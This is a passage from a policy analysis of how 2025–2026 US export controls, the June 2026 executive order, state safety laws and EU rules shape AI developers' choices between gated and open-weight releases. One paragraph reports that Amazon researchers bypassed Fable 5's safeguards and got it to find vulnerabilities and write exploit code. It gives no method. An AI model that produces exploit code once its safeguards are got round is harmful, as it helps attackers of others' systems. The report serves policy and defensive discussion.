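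The Diffusion rule controlled only the most capable models, and publishing a model's weights removed the control completely. The rule would therefore have penalized selective sharing of weights for the models where vetting matters most. The EU, by contrast, gives the most capable models no exemption.

The penalty applied only to the weights, though. Some developers who wanted an access tier for foreign researchers might instead have hosted the model on American servers and let those they approved use it there.

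Nobody can tell from this rule how developers would have behaved, because they never had to follow it. The Bureau had required compliance with most of it by 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced the rule's rescission on the ground that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers instead to a policy of not enforcing the rule. Under either description, developers have no duty to comply in practice, but they could plan with more confidence if the government had formally repealed the text.

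### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was already using a gated release when the US government turned to export controls again. In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its ability to find software security flaws made wider distribution too risky (Fortune, 2026). On 9 June, the company released two versions of a successor, hosting both and keeping the weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was available to everyone.

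Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce can use such a letter, known as an "is informed" notice, to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

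The order was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer because the order took effect at once and it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Many customers also used the models indirectly, through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company could breach the controls if its sales software or coding tools passed a foreign employee's request to one of the models. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

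Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws, and objected that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

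Anthropic later tested that claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, including some from competitors, so others could check.

The government restored access in steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed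 the change. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about bypasses.

### What the order means for hosted and gated models

Anthropic could comply with the June order within hours because it controlled the servers, so a government can force the shutdown of a hosted model. If a developer mainly wants its product to stay available, the order is a reason to let customers hold their own copies.

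The gate on Mythos 5 did not protect it from the order. Anthropic knew which organisations had access, but many of them presumably employed foreigners, and Anthropic could not separate those people from their colleagues overnight. The gate did help afterwards, because Commerce could list the approved organisations and restore their access four days before it cleared the public model, Fable 5. A similar list would have been useless for Fable 5 because Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people.

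The order also did not make large developers more open. On the day of the partial approval, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown writes that OpenAI did so at the government's request and described it as a short-term step towards wider release. The government's new powers of persuasion probably encouraged this staged release. A voluntary programme for testing models before release, created by an executive order on 2 June, also favoured staged release.

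The commercial explanation of release decisions would predict this. Leading American companies have much more to gain from negotiating with Commerce than from publishing their weights, and Anthropic restored both models within three weeks. A small company or a university would find it much harder to arrange daily talks with the government, so the same legal risk might affect its decision more.

### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

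The June order assumed that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner uses it. If that is right, a hosted researcher tier with foreign members could need a licence, just as shipping the weights does.

Earlier practice is strong evidence against treating remote access as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under the export rules. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such access.

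The regulations treat foreigners in the United States separately. For them, the question is whether using a model "releases" its technology. Harvard Law Review argues that it does not, because a user receives answers to prompts but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, they ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the version a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should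 not become controlled technology just because someone might use them for distillation.

The analogy is good but not decisive. Commerce could argue that distillation is more than a theoretical possibility, since it has become a standard way to build models. But that argument would justify controls on unusual query volumes better than a ban on every foreign user.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which individual answers could count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled cyber weapon might qualify, and a model that provides them plainly releases them to the person who asked. But the letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking and tax returns. To defend a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not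 reliably block the dangerous answers.

Treating access as a release would also create a problem for Commerce. If using Fable 5 releases its technology, then offering it to the general public looks much like publishing it, and published technology is outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review describes this exclusion as a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence is not easy to make, because users never receive the model itself and so cannot pass it on. But it would fit the public Fable 5 better than the restricted Mythos 5, which would again leave the gated model more exposed to the controls.

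Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended the immediate dispute but left the legal question unanswered. A developer planning hosted access for foreign researchers can therefore expect not to need a licence in ordinary times, but it cannot rule out another letter.

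### The open-weight paradox

Critics of these rules say export law controls models least when they are hardest to contain, which they call the open-weight paradox. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, finds it ironic that open-weight models have so far avoided restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick whether models that remained in unrestricted public use, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried Commerce in Anthropic's models.

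In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 was among the models that identified the same flaws and produced the same exploit. If the tests are right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could do with a model they could download for free. The tests do not show that open-weight models could match everything Mythos 5 could do, because the Amazon method did not unlock its most dangerous abilities.

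Enforcement explains part of the paradox. Once thousands of people have a file, a licence requirement would burden people who obey the law and stop hardly anyone else. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, notes that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. It makes sense to apply controls where the government can enforce them, and it can enforce them on a hosted model.

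But this explains only why the control should end after publication. Before publication, the developer has the only copies, so a licence requirement could work. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right points. The decision to publish is an obvious candidate.

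The better reasons for leaving developers free to publish are the benefits of open models, which persuaded the Bureau in 2025, and freedom of speech. Harvard Law Review connects the exclusion with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Both are good reasons to let Company A publish, but neither explains why Company B should need twenty licences to share the same file more cautiously. The paradox is therefore a stronger argument against the law's treatment of selective sharing than for controlling open weights.

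The complaint is also about theoretical incentives. The Diffusion rule never took effect in practice, and the June order concerned a company that did not want to publish, so neither is an example of a developer choosing open weights to avoid a licence.

### University research and accepted restrictions

American universities have faced a similar incentive for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results of fundamental research from the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The exclusion does not apply if the researchers have accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

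A university can lose the export-control exclusion for its research by accepting one such restriction. If a company funds a project on advanced sensors and the university lets it veto papers, the results may become controlled technology, and the university may need a licence before a doctoral student from India or China can work with them. Berkeley Lab warns its researchers that restricting team membership by citizenship also forfeits the exclusion.

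The rule is less strict about temporary limits. A sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's confidential information or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. Researchers may also volunteer for US government review and keep the exclusion if they publish in line with the outcome. If they accept a disqualifying restriction, the results qualify again once it expires.

A university that builds its own model could use this flexibility for a staged release. If it trains the model as fundamental research and tests it for three months with a firm plan to publish, it can reasonably argue that the weights remain outside the regulations during the test. If it decides to keep the weights restricted, they become subject to the regulations. US law thus treats a permanent gate worse than a delay. In the EU, by contrast, a three-month trial that places the model on the market triggers the full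 documentation duties.

The exclusion does little for a company that wants to give its own weights to academics, because it covers technology that comes out of research, not technology given to researchers so that they can do it. A developer might also reasonably want to review papers about dangerous abilities before publication and hold back the most dangerous details. That goes beyond protecting patents or confidential information, so an American university that agreed to it could lose the exclusion for its own findings.

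Universities have a clear reason to refuse these clauses or negotiate them away, but the rule alone does not show how often they do. They also have reasons unrelated to export law. Academics build careers on publications, doctoral students need to publish their theses, and many universities would defend open research whatever the regulations said. A refusal is therefore evidence of the exclusion's effect only if the university would otherwise have accepted the restriction.

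Even if universities often refused such restrictions, their refusals would be an imperfect guide to AI releases. A sponsor usually imposes the restriction in a research contract, and it may have little value to the university, but a developer chooses its own gate and presumably sees some benefit in it. Refusing a clause may also mean giving up the grant, while a developer usually saves money by dropping a gate. The parallel is closest for a university laboratory that has built a capable model with the help of foreign students and is considering permanently restricting the weights to approved researchers. If Commerce ever required a licence for such a model, the laboratory might need permission to let some of its own students keep working on it, a problem it could avoid by publishing the weights.

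## US safety rules: a testing plan that leaves out open weights, and state laws that do not

US export law favours published weights under a rule much older than modern AI. In August 2026 the White House reportedly made a similar exception deliberately, when it exempted open-weight models from a plan to test powerful models for hacking ability before release. California and New York have passed safety laws that apply to developers whether or not they publish their models' weights.

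### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The test does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

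Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

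Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. A developer that wants to give only a few defenders access is therefore asked to give the government access first.

The order does not mention open weights, and the exemption for them comes from the framework that agencies wrote afterwards. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

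### The exemption reported in August

On 4 August, officials presented the framework to staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not publish it, so reports of its contents rely on people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Several news organisations reported the exemption from their own sources, so its existence is fairly certain, but its exact wording is not.

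According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. While a covered model is under review, the company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

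Ramkumar describes an exemption for open models made by American companies, but Axios and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) mention no such limit. The difference has little effect on testing, because a voluntary American programme was unlikely to attract Chinese developers, but it could matter for other rules. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

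The exemption may not have lasted. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that even on 4 August, officials told companies they were considering adding open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. That change would remove most of the reward for openness. The framework covers only the most capable closed models, so open and closed models would become subject to testing at about the same level of capability.

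The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its publication, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This secrecy weakens any incentive the exemption creates, because developers can hardly plan a release around a rule they have not seen, especially if officials may already have changed it.

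### Arguments for and against exempting open weights

The administration has given no detailed public reason for the exemption. The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order contains general language about avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised the administration on AI, has warned that safety scrutiny could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, inferred that officials feared a few closed companies dominating AI more than they feared Chinese competition.

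Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, made a fuller case in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that testing suits a closed model because its developer controls the version customers use. After an open release, others can produce thousands of variants, so a test of the original could be out of date within days and give users false confidence. He also expects mandatory testing to burden small American developers more than large ones.

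Oktenli's point about small developers is reasonable, although a high capability threshold would exempt most of them. His argument about variants is weaker, because if the original model can break into a bank's network, so can an exact copy, and fine-tuning may make it more dangerous. A test before release would miss some risks, but it could find the most serious ones while the developer can still withhold the weights. Oktenli also concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with exempting a model because of how its developer releases it.

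The July open letter supporting open weights, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, makes a different argument. In the text on Microsoft's website, the signatories write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also write that outside researchers can find faults in open models that a closed developer might miss. They do not ask for an exemption from testing. They oppose "premature restrictions" and praise openness for allowing rigorous evaluation, so a company could sign the letter and still accept a test before release.

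Google and OpenAI signed a little late and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning open weights as a category. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt less capable ones from start-ups and universities.

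Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He thinks tests should determine how dangerous open models are.

Sacks and others have accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, and mandatory tests could slow down free competitors. But Anthropic would have to pass the same tests. Whatever Amodei's motives, his proposal would also remove the incentive to avoid scrutiny by publishing a dangerous model.

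### Limited access for defenders or open weights

Suppose an American company has a model that finds software flaws better than any other. It could host the model and give access only to organisations that protect important systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or it could publish the weights. Under the framework as reported on 4 August, limiting access would subject the company to up to 30 days of government review, restrictions on its staff and a government role in choosing the first users. Publishing the weights would trigger none of these requirements, even though attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders.

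As before, the company would switch to open weights only if the cost of the review (C) exceeded the extra value of limited access (G − O). For a company that sells access, C is mainly the cost of delay. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which meant that much of the review could not overlap with development.

Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for annual revenue of $65 billion. If a new model would increase that by 10%, delaying it by 30 days would cost Anthropic about $530 million, over a thousand times the highest estimate of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act. But if Anthropic published the weights and rivals offered the model so cheaply that Anthropic lost the whole increase, it would lose $6.5 billion in a year, about twelve times as much as from the delay.

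The comparison depends on how long the model sells before a better one replaces it. If that takes only three months, a 30-day delay costs the company a third of the added revenue, while publishing the weights could cost all of it. A closed company therefore has very little reason to open a commercially valuable model just to avoid this review.

The exemption could matter more to a developer that plans to publish anyway and is deciding whether to give defenders a month's head start. Suppose, for illustration, that it values immediate publication at $50 million and a staged release at $52 million. The gap is plausibly small because the developer earns little from protecting other people's networks. If only the staged release requires a review, and the review costs $5 million in delay and staff time, the developer will publish immediately.

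It is unclear whether such a developer would have to go through the review. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models, and the weights would still be closed during the month for defenders. Officials could treat the model as open because the developer plans to publish the weights, or as closed until the day they are published. The EU rules leave almost the same question unanswered for a researcher trial before an open release.

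The framework could also help developers who limit access, because the government could introduce them to hospitals, banks and utilities that they would struggle to vet alone. If this help is worth S to a developer, the developer gives up the gate only when C − S is greater than G − O. But the help depends on whom officials accept as trusted partners, and in August companies did not know whether any foreign government could be one.

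### Whether a voluntary test is a real cost

A developer can also keep its release gated and decline the review. C is therefore no more than what the developer would lose by refusing, and the order sets no penalty for refusing.

In practice, the largest companies seem reluctant to refuse the review. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone found a safety problem afterwards. They had just seen the government use export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. Forlini (2026) notes in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google had also given the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

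The review may not be a net burden for companies that cooperate. A company that has let the government test its model is in a better position if something later goes wrong, and may find it easier to persuade cautious customers. PYMNTS writes that whether a model had been tested had begun to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing AI suppliers. An open-weight developer might therefore want to volunteer for testing even though it is exempt.

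A small developer would probably lose very little by refusing. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. This modest burden is therefore least likely to fall on the developers most likely to change their plans because of it.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York base their main frontier safety laws on computing power and revenue. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a short report on each such model at or before release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two measures and takes effect in January 2027.

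Neither law exempts or prohibits open-weight models. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers both public downloads and hosted services. It requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", so it allows them to release weights.

These laws therefore resemble the case in which C applies to every release, so the duties do not change which release option a company prefers. A university whose model is below the computing threshold has no duties under SB 53 however it releases the model, so it would save nothing by removing a gate.

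SB 53 also makes one kind of staged release easier, because it does not treat a model as deployed when a developer shares it with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. A company could let researchers look for faults for three months before it had to publish the release report. In the EU, a similar trial might trigger the full documentation duties. The exception would probably not cover sharing the model with a utility that uses it to repair its own software, because that is ordinary use.

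SB 53 does not exempt developers that publish their model weights, but they may still have less to report under it. The law requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A company that hosts its model can see much of what users do with it, while one that has published the weights may never hear of an incident.

Congress could override these laws. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft circulating around the time of the June order would have temporarily blocked certain state AI laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal rule that exempted open weights, developers would have an incentive to release weights openly that the state laws do not give them.

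### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and mentions no distinction between open and closed ones. Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish model weights.

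The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. They can do most of this however they release a model, but they can monitor a deployed model only if they host it. An open-weight developer might meet this commitment by monitoring only its own hosted version, or the commitment might give it a reason not to release the weights.

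The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that broke its promises would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. Publishing a model's weights would not exempt a signatory from the commitments Mascellino describes.

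## How release choices changed from 2019 to 2026

The EU's exemption is the easiest of those described so far to test against developers' behaviour, because developers have known about it since EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. If the exemption pushes developers away from gated releases, those releases should have become rarer after one of these dates, mainly for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

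### Staged and researcher-only weights before the exemption

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Meanwhile, it shared larger versions with a few research groups that studied possible misuse.

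OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 and 6.07 for the next two largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone.

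The delay produced useful findings, but OpenAI did not fully control how long it lasted. Two computer science graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full-size model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API rather than releasing the weights in stages. It said the API would bring in revenue and make it easier to respond to misuse. The company best known for releasing model weights in stages had therefore switched to hosted access more than three years before the EU agreed on its exemption.

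Meta continued to limit weights to researchers for longer. In May 2022 it let anyone download the smaller models in its OPT family but gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. It set similar conditions for LLaMA in February 2023, and both times said it wanted to prevent misuse. Stability AI limited Stable Diffusion to researchers for only 12 days in August 2022.

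About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone posted its weights on the message board 4chan. In July 2023 Meta offered Llama 2 to anyone who filled in a form and accepted its licence, which required businesses with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta said it had received over 100,000 requests for LLaMA.

Meta is very unlikely to have dropped its researcher-only tier to gain the EU exemption. Llama 2 came out five months before the EU agreement, and the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 applied its duties on such models even if they were open-source. Llama 2's licence would not have qualified for the final exemption anyway.

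### Licence changes since 2023

The table lists prominent releases with the reasons their developers gave. Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW are standard licences that allow nearly any use.

| Release | Date | Gate or licence | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Four sizes in turn | Time to study misuse |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Approved researchers only | Preventing misuse |
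| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Researchers first, then everyone, with some uses banned | Ethical and legal use |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers only | Preventing misuse |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Form, and a limit on number of users | Faster innovation and safer models |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Countering censorship and bias |
| Gemma | February 2024 | Google's own terms, with some uses banned | Responsible use |
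| Qwen2 | June 2024 | Apache 2.0, except the largest model | Faster commercial adoption |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Llama terms, with EU users excluded | Unpredictable EU regulation |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Clear terms, and freedom to train on its outputs |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Wider access to American-made models |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | From May 2026 | OpenMDW | Easier adoption |
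| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Meta's own licence, with commercial limits | Freedom to run advanced models anywhere |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | Apache 2.0, with a gated download | Recording agreement to a usage policy |

Several companies moved to standard licences between the agreement and the start of the duties. Alibaba had required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission to use its Qwen1.5 models. It dropped that condition for most Qwen2 models in June 2024 and for the largest Qwen3 model in April 2025. DeepSeek replaced its own licence, which banned certain uses, with the MIT licence for R1.

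Mistral changed its licensing approach twice. It released its first models under Apache 2.0 in 2023, but in July 2024 it limited Mistral Large 2 to research use unless customers paid. In January 2025 it said it would return to Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models, and it released Mistral Large 3 under that licence in December 2025.

Google later dropped its own licence terms. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, still had them, but a list of licences retrieved in November 2026 for *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) includes a small Gemma 4 model under Apache 2.0. The same list has the small Nemotron 3 model under Nvidia's older licence, so Nvidia's change was not retroactive. OpenMDW (2026), the Linux Foundation project behind Nvidia's new licence, counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under that licence by the end of August.

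Other developers tightened their terms in 2026. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, its largest commercial users only had to display the model's name. A year later, Kimi K3's licence required large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* notes that the rest of the licence is about as permissive as MIT. It also reports that some smaller cloud companies have agreed to share revenue, while talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google are at an early stage. 钛媒体's *免费的代价* says open-source licences are becoming a tool for charging, and mentions Z.AI and MiniMax alongside Moonshot.

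Meta kept restrictions of the kind it had used for Llama and added a revenue limit. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) lists the conditions: products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept an acceptable use policy, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy the model. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

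Developers increasingly released small and medium-sized models under standard licences, but they added new commercial limits to several of the strongest open-weight models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also finds that leading releases still use custom licences.

### Licences that exclude EU users

European law clearly affected some licences. Meta's terms for the Llama 3.2 vision models and later Llama 4 gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although people elsewhere could download the models. Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences for some of its Hunyuan models.

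In 2024, Meta complained mainly about data protection law, which made it unsure whether it could train on Europeans' posts. The exclusion is therefore evidence that a developer will rewrite a licence because of a law, but not that it will do so for an openness exemption.

The AI Act now gives developers a further reason to exclude Europe. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines make the original developer responsible for a model that others build into products, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. By excluding the EU, a developer could keep its release gated and avoid the documentation requirements while losing only its European users.

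Let E be the value of a gated release that excludes the EU. The developer compares E with the value of full openness (O) and the value of a gated release after compliance costs (G − C). For the university laboratory in the earlier example, O was 450 and G − C was 400. If E were 470, the laboratory would exclude the EU instead of removing the gate. The exemption would not affect its choice, and researchers in the EU would lose access.

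### Whether gates became rarer

Developers of leading models had largely stopped limiting weights to researchers by the end of 2023, before the exemption could have had much effect. Lighter gates then became more common. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to label 2,875 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, which accounted for about half of all downloads there between June 2020 and August 2025. The table gives the shares of downloads by type of gate and licence.

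| Restriction | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users must accept conditions before downloading | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Licence includes an acceptable-use policy | 14.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

Models that also required users to share information about themselves made up another 1.2% of downloads in 2025, 1.7 times their average share in earlier years.

Gating rose in 2024, so the agreement of December 2023 probably did not strongly discourage it. The exemption may still have had a weak effect, since gating might have risen even more without it. The figures stop just as the duties began to apply, so they can show only whether developers acted in advance.

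Downloads are an imperfect measure of developers' choices. The Llama models are gated and very popular, so if users switched from Llama to Qwen, the gated share of downloads would fall even if no developer removed a gate. Many people also get gated models through ungated copies. Three organisations that repackage other developers' models, for example to run on ordinary laptops, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

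The fall in acceptable-use policies between 2023 and 2024 fits the exemption explanation better, but its timing raises doubts. The Commission did not publish its guidelines until July 2025, and they allow specific bans on dangerous uses. A developer who dropped such a ban in 2024 to qualify for the exemption would have been guessing at the rules, which turned out not to require this.

Custom terms remained common a year after the duties began. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate use policy. About a fifth of the models therefore came with use rules. These figures count models, not downloads, and do not show whether that share has changed since 2025.

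### Models below and above the systemic-risk line

Only models below 10^25 training operations can normally gain from the exemption, so a comparison across that line should help to separate its effect from general trends. Few developers publish the exact number of operations, but a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. PPC Land reports that the Commission accepts estimates of this general kind if they are within 30%. The table applies the formula to models released after the December 2023 agreement but before the duties began.

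| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | Meta's, with a user limit |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6 × 10^24 | Meta's, with a user limit |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Meta's, with a user limit |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 8 × 10^24 | Alibaba's, with a user limit |
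| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 2 × 10^24 | Google's, with banned uses |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | Meta's, with a user limit and EU users excluded |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | Apache 2.0 |

Seven of these eight models were below the threshold, and four of those had a user limit that would disqualify them from the exemption. Meta used the same licence for all three Llama 3.1 models, although only the largest was too big to qualify. It could have dropped the user limit for the 8B model at little commercial cost, since that model was the easiest for others to replace.

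These few well-known models are not a random sample. Their developers also had little reason to hurry, because models released before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

Both of Alibaba's 2024 models in the table were below the threshold, but it released the 7B model under a standard licence and the 72B model under a non-standard one. Both could have qualified for the exemption, so it does not explain the difference. Commercial value does, because a large cloud company could earn much more by hosting the stronger model.

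Releases after August 2025 give more support to the idea that the exemption influences developers. Google dropped its own terms for the small Gemma models, which could benefit from the exemption, and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 three days after the duties began. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which is less than 8 × 10^24 operations even if the chips ran at full 16-bit speed throughout. But both companies already document larger, closed models for regulators, so the exemption probably saves them little work.

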